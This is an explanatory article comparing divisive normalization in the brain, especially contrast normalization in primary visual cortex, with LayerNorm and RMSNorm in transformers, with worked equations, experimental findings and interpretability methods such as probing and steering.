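# Divisive normalization in brains and where transformers encode intensity, confidence and salience

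## What is divisive normalization, and why compare brains with language models?

Divisive normalization is a computation that many neurons use to scale their responses. Each neuron divides the input that drives it by a constant plus the pooled activity of a group of neurons, usually its neighbours. David Heeger developed the model in the early 1990s to explain the responses of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Researchers have since reported the same computation in many parts of the brain, where it serves different purposes, so they call it a canonical computation.

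Large language models contain a similar step in every layer. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) introduced it as an engineering technique to shorten training and steady the activity inside a network. Within months, *Normalizing the Normalizers* (2016) compared it with the brain's version.

Dividing by overall activity removes information about overall strength. This often helps, for example in recognizing the same face at noon and at dusk. But an animal sometimes needs to know how bright the light is, and a language model's task sometimes depends on whether a reviewer was mildly annoyed or furious. A system that divides must then carry the strength in some other form. For decades, neuroscientists have studied where brains carry it, usually by recording from a small sample of the neurons involved. In a language model with public weights, researchers can read and overwrite every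 internal number. They can therefore use findings about brains to guess where to look in a model and then test those guesses, provided the two operations are similar enough for the guesses to carry over.

### Firing rates and the normalization pool

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. A neuron in the visual cortex responds only to one small patch of the visual field, and it responds most strongly to certain patterns in that patch, such as a vertical edge. The patch and the pattern together make up its receptive field. A single firing rate is ambiguous, because 20 spikes per second might come from a faint vertical edge or from a bold edge tilted slightly away from vertical.

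For this reason, neuroscientists look at populations of neurons. A list of the firing rates of *n* neurons is a vector, which has a length and a direction. The length (or norm) is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The direction is the pattern of relative values left after dividing each entry by the length. For example, doubling both rates in (30, 10) gives (60, 20), which has the same direction but twice the length. Swapping them gives (10, 30), which has the same length but a different direction. In the simplest picture, direction depends on what the stimulus is and length on how strong it is.

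Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, give divisive normalization in nearly its barest form. Without their outer activation function it reads

$$R_i = \gamma\,\frac{D_i}{\sigma + \sum_j D_j}$$

Here $D_i$ is the drive to neuron *i*, and the sum runs over the normalization pool, the group of units whose activity goes into the divisor. The factor $\gamma$ sets the ceiling. The semi-saturation constant $\sigma$ sets how much input it takes to reach half of that ceiling. (The full equation for visual cortex adds exponents and weights.)

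If two neurons form a single normalization pool, with $\gamma = 100$ and $\sigma = 10$, drives of 30 and 10 produce responses of 60 and 20. Doubling both drives gives about 67 and 22, and multiplying the original drives by ten gives about 73 and 24. The ratio between the responses stays at three to one, but the tenfold increase in input raises total output by only about a fifth. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* (Pal, Rawat and colleagues, 2026) compares the operation to normalizing the length of a vector, and the comparison becomes more accurate as the drive grows relative to $\sigma$.

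The retina does something similar with light. Light is about ten billion times more intense on a sunny day than on an overcast night, a range far wider than any neuron's range of responses. Photoreceptors cope partly by dividing out the background level, so their responses follow contrast, which is how much the light and dark parts of a scene differ relative to its average brightness. In the fruit fly's smell system, an odour that does not drive a given neuron still lowers that neuron's response to an odour that does, because it adds to the divisor. In primary visual cortex, stripes at an angle that does not drive a neuron have the same effect. Pal and colleagues also list examples in hearing, touch, working memory and decision-making.

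The evidence for divisive normalization is weaker in valuation, meaning how the brain represents what an option is worth. In the lateral intraparietal area, a part of monkey cortex that helps plan eye movements, a neuron fires more when its own target offers more water and less when the other targets offer more in total. *Flexible control of representational dynamics in a disinhibition-based model of decision-making* fits those firing rates with a normalization model that has only two free parameters and accounts for 96% of their variance. But *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* reports that divisive normalization describes people's learned values poorly, and that there is little neural evidence for it in the brain's main valuation areas. Both findings could be right if the parietal signals reflect perception and attention more than value.

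### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up a vector of numbers for each token, and this vector is the start of the token's residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

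Layers come in pairs. The first of each pair, the attention layer, moves information between tokens. It computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for each token that the current one may draw on. The match between query and key gives a score $c_i$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{c_i}}{\sum_j e^{c_j}}$$

The weights are positive and add up to one, and the current token receives the weighted sum of the values. A feedforward layer (also called an MLP) then processes each token separately. After the last pair, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Softmax depends on the differences between logits, so multiplying all the logits by the same number changes the probabilities. With two candidates,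 logits of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%, while logits of 4 and 2 give 88% and 12%.

One step is still missing. Before a layer uses what it reads from the stream, it normalizes it. In the version of Ba and colleagues, LayerNorm, the layer subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation $s$:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{s} + b_i$$

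The numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ are a gain and an offset for each dimension, which the model learns in training and then applies identically to every token. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that the useful part was the rescaling and dropped the mean:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

RMSNorm scales every vector to the same length, $\sqrt{n}$, where $n is the number of components, before applying the learned gains. In tests, networks with RMSNorm performed about as well as those with LayerNorm and ran 7% to 64% faster, depending on the model. Most open-weight language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm, according to *Bug or Feature²* (2026).

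The placement of normalization matters as much as its formula. In most current text-generating transformers, each layer normalizes its own copy of the input and leaves the residual stream itself unchanged (*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, 2026). The stream's length therefore grows with depth as each layer adds to it, and a final normalization comes just before the logits. Some models normalize in more places. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model with an RMSNorm on both sides of every attention and feedforward layer, and another on the queries and keys, mainly to keep training stable.

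### What scaling cannot change

Elhage and colleagues leave normalization out of their toy models because it can be folded into the neighbouring weights, except for a scaling that varies with the input. That scaling is central to the question of where transformers encode strength.

Multiply every entry of a vector $x$ by a positive number $k$. Its root mean square also becomes $k$ times larger, so the two factors cancel:

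$$\text{RMSNorm}(kx)_i = g_i\,\frac{k\,x_i}{k\,\text{RMS}(x)} = \text{RMSNorm}(x)_i$$

The same holds for LayerNorm, because the mean and the standard deviation both grow by the factor $k$. With the gains at one, RMSNorm turns (30, 10), (60, 20) and (300, 100) all into (1.34, 0.45). In the two neurons with those drives, $\sigma$ preserved a trace of the increase, but RMSNorm removes it, apart from the effect of a tiny number that programmers add to prevent division by zero.

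A layer that reads a normalized vector therefore cannot respond to the vector's original length. It can respond to strength only if strength affects the vector's direction. This can happen, for example, when some part of the vector (a reference component) stays nearly constant across inputs, so the rest can be compared with it.

The length of the residual stream vector still has an indirect effect. If a researcher doubles the vector halfway through the network, the next layer reads the same normalized vector as before and writes the same update, but that update changes the direction of the longer vector less. Later layers then read a different direction. Doubling the vector at the final normalization, however, leaves every logit unchanged.

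### Intensity, confidence and salience

So far, "strength" has covered intensity, confidence and salience, which are different things. Intensity is how strongly a feature is present in the input, such as the contrast of a striped pattern or the displeasure in a hotel review, which is greater when the review says "vile" than when it says "disappointing". Confidence is how likely the system considers its own estimate or answer to be correct. An observer can be more or less sure that the stripes lean left, and a model can give more or less probability to "Paris" when the text asks for the capital of France. Salience is how strongly an item competes for further processing. A red berry among green leaves is highly salient, as is the word "not" in a sentence whose meaning depends on it.

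Intensity, confidence and salience often rise together. A bold pattern is easier to judge than a faint one and also harder to ignore. But confidence can be high when intensity is low. A single dim star in a clear black sky is easy to locate, and "the soup was slightly too salty" is mild but clearly criticism. Intensity can also be high without confidence: "oh, wonderful" is strong language that may express delight or its opposite. Something intense can also lack salience. A tennis player takes no notice of the sunlit wall behind the ball, though it may be the brightest thing in view, and a furious paragraph about parking in a hotel review hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether the rooms were quiet. An experimenter who varies only the contrast of a picture may well change all three at once, and then cannot tell which one the neurons responded to.

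### Decodable and used

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to predict something about the text, such as how angry a review is. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit probing with revealing much of what model activity contains, but urge care about what the mere presence of information can establish. The model may never use the information about anger that a probe finds.

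Neuroscientists know the problem well. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* points out that a powerful enough decoder could probably classify images from recordings of the retina, but this would not mean that the retina's main purpose is to classify images. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* frames the issue as whether the experimenter or the rest of the cortex receives the signal.

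The mismatch can occur in either direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, replacing the activity of the tokens that cover the objects flipped the answer, although probes there recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes decoded the count accurately from those tokens, but replacing their activity no longer affected the answer.

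It is easy to make this kind of mistake with the length of the residual stream, because an experimenter can compute it in one line of code, while a layer that normalizes its input has no direct access to it. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, split each vector $h$ into its length $\lVert h \rVert$ and its direction $h/\lVert h \rVert$, then train one probe on the raw vector, one on the direction and one on the length alone. These probes can show where the information is, but not whether the model uses it.

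To show that a model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to intervene on the model. In ablation, the researcher removes a component, for instance by setting it to zero, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applies ablation to features that a probe relies on. Removing features that the model also relied on flipped its output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe used.

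To steer a model, a researcher adds a vector $s$, which stands for some concept, to the stream, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha s$. Aparin and Gaintseva note that this changes both the direction and the length of $h$. The same $\alpha$ can also be a small change in one model and a large one in another, because the stream vector is longer in larger models. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), an audit of supposed parallels between neuroscience and language models, therefore sets the size of the change to a fixed fraction of the stream vector's length. It counts a direction as causal only if adding it makes the target concept more probable relative to a control concept, adding the control's direction does the reverse, and adding random directions has no such effect.

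## How does visual cortex divide out contrast, and how much contrast is left?

Much of the evidence for divisive normalization comes from experiments with gratings, which are patterns of parallel light and dark stripes. Experimenters can change a grating's orientation and contrast independently, so they can test separately how a neuron's response depends on the pattern and on the pattern's strength. A grating has 100% contrast when its dark stripes are completely black, and 0% when it is uniform grey.

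### What a linear model could not explain

The simplest account of neurons in primary visual cortex (V1) is linear. Each neuron adds up the light in its receptive field, counting it positively in some places and negatively in others, and fires in proportion to the total, or stays silent if the total is negative. A neuron whose positive and negative regions are vertical strips responds strongly to vertical stripes that line up with them. Horizontal stripes cross all the regions equally, so their effects cancel. The linear model also predicts that doubling the contrast doubles the response, and that the response to two overlaid gratings is the sum of the responses to each alone.

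Both predictions fail. As contrast rises, the firing rate climbs and then levels off. A grating tilted away from the neuron's preferred orientation (the one that drives it best) produces a much lower firing rate, but the response levels off at the same contrast, so the leveling off can't be explained by the neuron reaching its maximum rate. As a result, the neuron's relative preference among orientations is the same for low-contrast gratings as for high-contrast ones. If the maximum rate were the cause, high-contrast gratings at many orientations would all drive the neuron to that rate, and its preference would weaken.

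A grating that does not drive a neuron on its own lowers the neuron's response when overlaid on one that does. A linear model cannot explain this effect, called cross-orientation suppression, because in such a model the added grating would make no difference.

*Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex* (Heeger, 1992) kept the linear stage and added mutual inhibition between the cells, which effectively divides their responses by the image's contrast.

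### Heeger's equation

With the exponent that the simplified formula in the previous section left out, the equation is

$$R_i = \gamma\,\frac{D_i^{\,n}}{\sigma^n + \sum_j D_j^{\,n}}$$

The drive $D_i$ is the output of the linear stage, with negative values set to zero. For a given pattern, it is proportional to contrast. The exponent $n$ exaggerates differences between drives before the division. With an exponent of 2, a drive twice as large counts four times as much. Recorded V1 neurons have exponents between about 1 and 3.5, with an average near 2. The pool includes neuron *i* and neurons that prefer other orientations. $\sigma$ is now the contrast at which a well-matched grating produces half the maximum response.

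Heeger (1993), in *Modeling Simple-Cell Direction Selectivity With Normalized, Half-Squared, Linear Operators*, simulated 240 such cells, which covered four orientations and five stripe widths. Cells that differed only in preferred orientation shared a single divisor. When such cells view one grating of contrast $c$, all their drives grow in proportion to $c$. With suitable units, the equation then reduces to

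$$R_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{c^n}{\sigma^n + c^n}$$

Here $\gamma_i$ depends only on how well the grating's orientation suits the neuron, and the fraction depends only on contrast. Changing the contrast multiplies every neuron's response by the same factor, so the responses level off together and the neurons keep their orientation preferences. This also explains cross-orientation suppression, because a second grating enlarges the pool and so reduces the responses of neurons that it does not drive.

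A grating that flickers in place is mathematically the sum of two gratings, each with half the contrast, that drift in opposite directions. A linear model can therefore predict a neuron's response to drift from its response to flicker, but in recordings these predictions were wrong. In Heeger's model, a drifting grating of contrast $c$ adds $c^2$ to the pool, while a flickering grating of the same contrast adds only $(c/2)^2 + (c/2)^2 = c^2/2$. In the 1993 simulations, the resulting difference in the divisor, together with the squaring, reproduced the pattern of errors. The recordings came first, so the model explained these errors after the fact.

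### A worked example

In the table, the exponent is 2, the maximum response is 1 and the semi-saturation constant is 10%, the value in the 1993 simulations. The table compares a neuron that prefers the grating's orientation with one that prefers a tilted grating and so receives half the drive. The last column shows the first neuron's response with the semi-saturation constant set to zero.

| Contrast | Matched neuron | Tilted neuron | Matched neuron, $\sigma = 0$ |
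|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.050 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.125 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.200 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.94 | 0.235 | 1.00 |

The matched neuron responds four times as strongly as the tilted one at every contrast, because the tilted neuron gets half the drive and the drive is squared. The responses preserve the absolute level of contrast less well. Between 5% and 40%, contrast rises eightfold and the squared drive rises 64-fold, but the response rises less than fivefold. Most of that increase comes at low contrast. Doubling contrast from 5% to 10% adds 0.30 to the response, whereas doubling it from 40% to 80% would add only 0.04.

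With a horizontal 40% grating over a vertical 10% grating, the response of the neuron that prefers vertical falls from 0.50 to about 0.06, because its numerator is still $10^2 = 100$ but its divisor is now $100 + 100 + 1600 = 1800$. The divisor of the neuron that prefers horizontal grows proportionally much less, so its response drops only from 0.94 to 0.89. The ratio between the two responses is 16 to 1, the square of the ratio between the contrasts, so the relative strength of the gratings is fully preserved. The two responses add up to almost exactly what the 40% grating produces alone.

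Without the constant $\sigma$, the total response would be the same at every contrast, and only the ratios between responses would remain. When contrast is well below $\sigma$, the divisor hardly changes, so the total response still tracks contrast closely. Suppression is also weak at low contrast. A 2% grating loses only about 4% of its response when a second 2% grating is added, while a 40% grating loses almost half when a second 40% grating is added. *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* describes a corresponding trend in recordings, where the response to strong stimuli shown together is smaller than the sum of the separate responses, but the difference shrinks as contrast drops, and for weak stimuli the combined response can even exceed the sum.

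### Two gratings in a population of neurons

Early tests of the equation used neurons whose preferred orientation matched one of the gratings, but most neurons in V1 match neither. Busse, Wade and Carandini (2009), in *Representation of Concurrent Stimuli by Population Activity in Visual Cortex*, therefore recorded from a 10-by-10 grid of electrodes over 16 square millimetres of V1 in anaesthetized cats, and sorted the recording sites by preferred orientation. A single grating produced a hump of activity centred on its orientation, and higher contrast made the hump taller but no wider. A formula in which contrast changes only the hump's height explained 98.5% of the variance on average across nine data sets.

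The team then overlaid two gratings, and described the result as a weighted sum of the humps that each produced alone. When both gratings had 12% contrast, each hump had a weight of 0.77. When one had 12% and the other 50%, the weights were 0.02 and 0.92. The 12% grating, which produced a large response by itself, had almost vanished from the population's activity. Even a twofold difference was enough to tip the balance: a 6% grating overlaid on a 12% one had a weight of 0.24, against 0.99 for its stronger partner. (In the worked example, the weights for 10% and 40% come to 0.11 and 0.94.)

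A model with separate weights for every combination of contrasts has 21 free parameters. The normalization equation has five and fitted the data nearly as well, scoring about 92% on the team's measure of fit compared with 94%. The same five parameters work both when the two gratings have similar contrasts and when their contrasts are far apart. Assuming equal weights works only in the first case, and assuming that the response depends only on the stronger grating works only in the second.

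Anaesthesia does not seem to explain the results in cats. Busse and colleagues showed similar gratings to awake people wearing 128 scalp electrodes, and made the two gratings flicker at different rates to separate the brain's responses to each. The equation explained 96% of the variance in the signals they traced to V1. The fitted constant was 12% and the exponent was 1.4, almost the same as for comparable signals in the cats.

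Such strong competition affects later stages of vision. Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT), which receives input from V1, can respond to the overall motion of two overlaid gratings that drift in different directions. In a simulation, Busse and colleagues gave one grating 75% contrast and the other 25%. With normalization in V1, the simulated MT neuron responded mostly to the stronger grating's motion rather than the overall motion. This shift was much smaller when they left normalization out.

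The cat data also show that a population retains more contrast than a typical neuron does. The median exponent was 2.2 in the 75 V1 neurons that the team recorded individually, but 1.0 for the population as a whole, which gives the population a much gentler response curve. Neurons differ in their semi-saturation constants, so some neurons' responses are still rising after others have levelled off. Between 50% and 100% contrast, the equation implies that the response grows by 18% with the average values for the population, compared with 10% for a single neuron with the median constant and exponent.

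### Which neurons belong to the pool?

The standard model assumes that all neurons with overlapping receptive fields contribute equally to the pool, whatever orientation they prefer. In *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* (2021), Burg, Cadena and colleagues instead learned the pool from data. They used recordings from 166 V1 neurons in two awake macaques that viewed a series of natural images and textures for 60 milliseconds each. Their model passed each image through 32 learned filters, divided each filter's output by a sum of all 32 outputs with learned weights, and combined the results to predict every neuron's spikes.

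Filters with similar orientations divided each other more. Those within 45 degrees contributed 1.5 times as much to the divisor as those further away, and the most similar filters contributed 2.3 times as much as those at right angles. The average exponent was 1.61, in line with the recordings from gratings. The model also showed cross-orientation suppression of at least 10% in half of its simulated neurons, although its training data contained only natural images and textures. An otherwise identical model without division showed almost no suppression.

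However, adding division improved spike predictions more than learning the pool's weights did. Burg and colleagues measured the share of variance each model explained, excluding random variation between repeated viewings of the same image. The model without division explained 46.6%, the model with an equally weighted pool 48.9%, and the model with a learned pool 49.6%. Although the gain from learning the weights is small, their pattern is unlikely to be noise in the fit, because the contribution to the divisor fell steadily as the difference in orientation grew.

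Human brain imaging also provides evidence against a pool that weights all orientations equally. Fang, Bloem and colleagues (2023), in *Normalization by orientation-tuned surround in human V1-V3*, compared responses to straight parallel lines and to winding ones. The classical model could not explain the relative size of the two responses. They propose that the area around each receptive field contributes most to the divisor when its orientation matches. Straight lines would then suppress each other more than winding lines, whose neighbouring parts often point in different directions.

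If the pool is tuned, the ratios between neurons' responses can change with contrast. In the worked example, the matched and tilted neurons shared a divisor, so their responses stayed at four to one. If the matched neuron has a larger pool, its response is held back more as contrast rises, and the ratio shrinks. The pattern of activity would then still depend on contrast after its overall size had been divided out. For single gratings this dependence is probably weak, since the hump of activity in the cats kept nearly the same shape at all contrasts.

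### How much neurons differ

The strength of normalization varies greatly between neighbouring neurons. Zayyad, Maunsell and MacLean (2023), in *Normalization in mouse primary visual cortex*, overlaid two gratings of 50% contrast at right angles and compared each neuron's response to the pair with the sum of its responses to the separate gratings. Among 341 neurons imaged in awake mice, the median response to the pair was 74% of the sum, whereas simple averaging would give 50%. A quarter of the neurons responded at above 94% of the sum, so they barely normalized, and another quarter responded at below 60%. Electrode recordings from 63 units in other mice gave a median of 77%.

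The corresponding figure in macaque MT is about 67%, which suggests stronger normalization. But both the species and the brain area differ, and MT receives signals that V1 has already normalized, so the extra suppression may have accumulated over successive stages of processing.

Song, Ruff and colleagues (2026), in *Neuronal heterogeneity of normalization strength in a circuit model*, investigated why normalization strength varies between neurons. They simulated a network of spiking neurons that receives input from V1 and compared it with recordings from macaque MT and V4, another visual area beyond V1. Both the simulated and the recorded neurons ranged from nearly adding their responses to two images to roughly averaging them. In both, neurons with similar normalization strength also tended to fluctuate together from trial to trial.

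The researchers could measure every current a neuron received in the simulation. In strongly normalizing neurons, inhibition from other neurons in the same area was especially large when both images appeared, compared with when each appeared alone. This relative inhibition accounted for far more of the variation in normalization strength (a correlation of −0.70) than excitation from V1 (0.19) or from within the area (0.22). Weakening the connections within the area narrowed the spread in normalization strength. The variation also seems useful, because simulated networks with more of it carried more information about the images.

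### How a circuit can divide

Neurons receive currents that add and subtract, but they may divide through shunting inhibition. An inhibitory neuron opens channels in the membrane of its target, and current leaks out through them. By Ohm's law, the change in voltage is $V = I/g$, where $I$ is the incoming current and $g$ is the conductance, or leakiness, of the membrane. Doubling the conductance halves the voltage change. If neurons throughout the pool drive the inhibition, it divides the target's response by an amount that grows with the pool's activity.

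A leakier membrane should also respond faster, and responses in the retina do speed up as contrast rises. The evidence from V1 is less favourable because conductance there grows with contrast but also depends on the grating's orientation. If conductance reflected only a pool shared by all orientations, it should not depend on orientation.

Experiments that block inhibition suggest that normalization works through different mechanisms in different animals. The chemical GABA carries most fast inhibition in the brain. In the fruit fly's smell system, a drug that blocks GABA's action greatly reduces how much one odour suppresses the response to another. In mammalian V1, blocking the main fast-acting type of GABA receptor left both contrast saturation and cross-orientation suppression unchanged, so inhibition through these receptors is not essential for those two effects.

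Some of the division may happen before signals reach V1. The thalamus relays signals from the eyes to the cortex, and its neurons' responses already level off as contrast rises. The synapses that carry these signals can also weaken with use, so when two gratings drive the same synapses, each weakens the transmission of the other's signal. This would explain why cross-orientation suppression is so fast and why it, like the responses of thalamic neurons, is largely independent of orientation. Busse and colleagues found strong suppression in electrical activity below the threshold for spikes, which is consistent with a cause that acts before V1 neurons spike.

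Stimuli outside the receptive field also suppress V1 neurons, and this surround suppression seems to need more than one mechanism. Henry, Jazayeri and colleagues (2020), in *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits*, drove each of 106 macaque neurons with a steady grating while the grating around it switched orientation every 20 milliseconds. They looked back from each spike to find which surrounding orientations had made spikes less likely, and how long before. In 55% of the neurons, some suppression did not depend on orientation. It came mainly from just outside the receptive field and peaked after about 55 milliseconds. Matching orientations also caused suppression in 79% of the neurons, which came from further away and peaked after about 76 milliseconds.

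### Division by turning down amplification

A circuit can also divide by reducing how much it amplifies its input. Many neurons in the cortex excite each other, which amplifies their activity. If inhibitory neurons weaken this feedback as activity grows, the circuit amplifies faint inputs much more than strong ones.

Rawat, Heeger and Martiniani (2024), in *Unconditional stability of a recurrent neural circuit implementing divisive normalization*, study a circuit of this kind. With one excitatory neuron, one inhibitory neuron and the weights set to one, it reads

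$$\tau_y\frac{dy}{dt} = -y + z + (1-\sqrt{a})\,y$$

$$\tau_a\frac{da}{dt} = -a + \sigma^2 + y^2 a$$

Here $z$ is the input, $y$ is the voltage of the excitatory neuron, $a$ is the voltage of the inhibitory neuron, and the two $\tau$s set how quickly each changes. The last term of the first equation is the excitatory neuron's feedback to itself, which shrinks as $a$ grows. Once the circuit settles, both rates of change are zero. The first equation then gives $y = z/\sqrt{a}$, and putting this into the second gives $a = \sigma^2 + z^2$. The firing rate in this model is the square of the voltage, so

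$$y^2 = \frac{z^2}{\sigma^2 + z^2}$$

This is Heeger's equation with an exponent of 2. In the worked example, the circuit multiplies its input by 8.9 at 5% contrast and by 2.4 at 40%.

Circuits with strong feedback can easily become unstable, but Rawat and colleagues proved that this one returns to its steady state after small disturbances, for any parameters and any number of neurons, provided that each excitatory neuron feeds back only to itself. For more general feedback, they proved stability in the two-neuron circuit and found it in simulations of larger ones. Older circuit models reproduce the normalization equation only approximately, and only for some parameters. This circuit reproduces it exactly because it was designed to, so the match shows only that a cortex-like circuit could divide in this way.

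Feedback also takes time to act, so in Heeger's 1993 model, which uses feedback as well, a new stimulus sets off a burst of firing before the division takes full effect. The burst is shorter at higher contrast. Recorded V1 neurons also fire in a burst when a stimulus appears, so the timing of a response may retain some information about contrast that its steady level has lost.

### One equation, several possible mechanisms

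The normalization equation describes responses without identifying which of the many candidate mechanisms produces them. *Functional implications of orientation maps in primary visual cortex* describes a model in which cross-orientation suppression originates in the thalamus, with no divisive normalization in V1. Given the same contrasts as the cats, the model also shifts from adding the gratings to responding mainly to the stronger one. The equation's fit is therefore weak evidence for any particular circuit. Busse and colleagues themselves called the circuitry "far from clear", and Song and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the physiological basis of normalization was still unclear.

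We need to know the mechanism to predict the effect of a drug, or of silencing one type of neuron. To work out how much contrast the rest of the brain can recover from V1, we mostly need the relationship between contrast and response, which can be the same whether the division happens in the thalamus, in V1 or in both.

The equation also describes that relationship incompletely. Burg and colleagues trained a more flexible network, with three layers and no explicit division, on the same macaque recordings. It explained 52.3% of the variance, compared with 49.6% for the model with the learned pool, so V1's responses to natural images have some regular structure that this form of division does not capture.

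## Why would a brain divide out intensity?

Without division, many V1 neurons that respond to the same part of a scene would all signal its contrast, in addition to their own information about the local pattern. According to efficient coding theory, sensory systems should avoid such repetition. *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli and Olshausen, 2001) traces the idea to Fred Attneave in 1954 and Horace Barlow in 1961.

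The argument starts from two limits. A neuron can fire only so fast, so it has a limited number of distinguishable levels to signal with, and every spike costs energy. If an observer could predict neuron B's firing rate from neuron A's, then B would be spending its range and its energy on repeating A. The pair would carry more information if B signalled only what A leaves open. For a whole population, the ideal is statistical independence, where knowing some neurons' responses is no help in predicting the others'. (This is an idealization. Real neurons are noisy, and some repetition lets the errors average out.)

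Whether neurons' responses are independent depends on what the animal sees. Researchers can therefore test the theory by measuring natural images, working out which computation would make responses to them independent, and checking whether neurons perform it.

### Uncorrelated, yet large together

In a simple example, two linear filters, like those in the first stage of Heeger's model, look at neighbouring parts of an image. Each filter outputs +1 or −1 in faint regions and +10 or −10 in bold regions, and the two signs are independent. The product of the outputs averages zero, so they are uncorrelated. But the outputs are not independent, because if one is 10, the other must be 10 or −10.

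Dividing each output by the size of the other removes this dependence. Each result is +1 or −1 in both regions, and the signs are still independent. Subtraction can't remove the dependence, because the best linear prediction of the second output from the first is always zero. Replacing the outputs with their sum and difference doesn't help either, because a sum of 20 guarantees a difference of 0.

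Schwartz and Simoncelli (2001), in *Natural signal statistics and sensory gain control*, found this kind of dependence in photographs and sound recordings. They ran pairs of filters over each image and sorted the second filter's outputs by the first's. The second filter's average output stayed near zero, but its spread widened as the first filter's output moved further from zero. Sound filters tuned to 2,000 and 2,840 Hz showed the same pattern. The dependence appeared even when the filters did not overlap or were optimized for independence. It disappeared in white noise, so it comes from the natural signals and not from the filters.

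Wainwright, Schwartz and Simoncelli (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Divisive Normalization*, explain why the outputs of different filters at the same place in an image tend to be large or small together. An edge or a corner drives filters of several orientations and sizes. The signs and relative sizes of their outputs depend on the feature's exact position and angle, but its contrast scales all the outputs together.

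Sinz and Bethge (2013), in *Temporal Adaptation Enhances Efficient Contrast Gain Control on Natural Images*, also set out a general argument that no set of linear filters can make the outputs independent. Once filters have removed all correlations from natural images, the outputs form a cloud of points that is roughly round, meaning it looks the same from every direction. Any further linear step that keeps the outputs uncorrelated only rotates the cloud, which leaves its shape unchanged. The only round cloud with independent coordinates is a Gaussian one, with a bell curve along every axis. The cloud from natural images isn't Gaussian, because it has more outputs near zero and more very large ones than a Gaussian would.

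### Fitting the divisor to photographs and sounds

Schwartz and Simoncelli assumed that a filter's expected squared output is a constant plus a weighted sum of its neighbours' squared outputs. If so, dividing by that quantity removes the dependence:

$$R_i = \frac{L_i^2}{\sigma^2 + \sum_j w_{ij}\,L_j^2}$$

Here $L_i$ is the output of filter *i*. This is Heeger's equation with an exponent of 2 and a separate weight for each neighbour, but its terms now describe the statistics of the scene. The weight $w_{ij}$ is large if neighbour *j* predicts the size of filter *i*'s output well. The constant $\sigma^2$ is the variance that the neighbours cannot predict.

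The researchers chose the weights that made the filters' actual outputs most probable, using ten standard test photographs and nine recordings of speech and animal sounds. They used no neural data to choose the weights, but they did set $\sigma$ to match each cell's sensitivity. They then simulated published experiments.

The fitted model reproduced the effects that Heeger's equal weights explain, such as cross-orientation suppression, and several that they do not. For example, surrounding gratings suppress V1 neurons more when their orientation matches. The model reproduces this because edges in photographs tend to continue, so neighbouring filters with the same orientation predict each other well. The model fitted to sounds also reproduced an effect in the cat's auditory nerve, where a second tone suppresses a fibre's response to its preferred tone more at 1.25 times the preferred frequency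 than at 2.08 times.

Tuning also changes with input strength. V1 neurons prefer smaller gratings at high contrast, and auditory nerve fibres respond to a broader range of frequencies when sounds are loud. In the model, $\sigma^2$ dominates the divisor when the input is weak, so the weights have little effect on the response until the input is strong.

All these recordings were made between 1971 and 2000, so the model explained known effects and predicted no new ones. It was also compared with typical cells rather than a whole population. But its weights came only from photographs and sounds, which left little room to adjust the model to fit the neurons. Burg and colleagues later learned a normalization pool from macaque spikes, and it also gives the most weight to similar orientations.

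### A multiplier shared by the neighbourhood

The Gaussian scale mixture is a model of how such outputs arise. It treats each filter's output as the product of two numbers:

$$L_i = v\,g_i$$

Each filter has its own pattern value $g_i$, which follows a bell curve centred on zero. All the filters in a neighbourhood share the positive multiplier $v$. Coen-Cagli, Dayan and Schwartz (2012), in *Cortical Surround Interactions and Perceptual Salience via Natural Scene Statistics*, describe $v$ as a relatively global property, such as contrast, that changes smoothly across the image. If the pattern values are independent, the outputs are uncorrelated, but a large $v$ makes all of them likely to be large in magnitude. Salisbury, Palmer and Rieke (2025), in *A dynamic scale-mixture model of motion in natural scenes*, found that the model also describes the velocities of points in films of natural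 scenes.

The brain receives only the products, so it has to estimate $v$. If the pattern values have an average square of one, the root mean square of the outputs is a reasonable estimate. The table shows the same pattern in a faint region and a bold one.

| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Filter 4 | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern $g$ | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.8 | −1.0 | 0.9 |
| Output, $v = 2$ | 2.4 | −0.8 | 1.6 | −2.0 | 1.8 |
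| Output, $v = 20$ | 24 | −8 | 16 | −20 | 18 |
| Either output after division | 1.33 | −0.44 | 0.89 | −1.11 | 1 |

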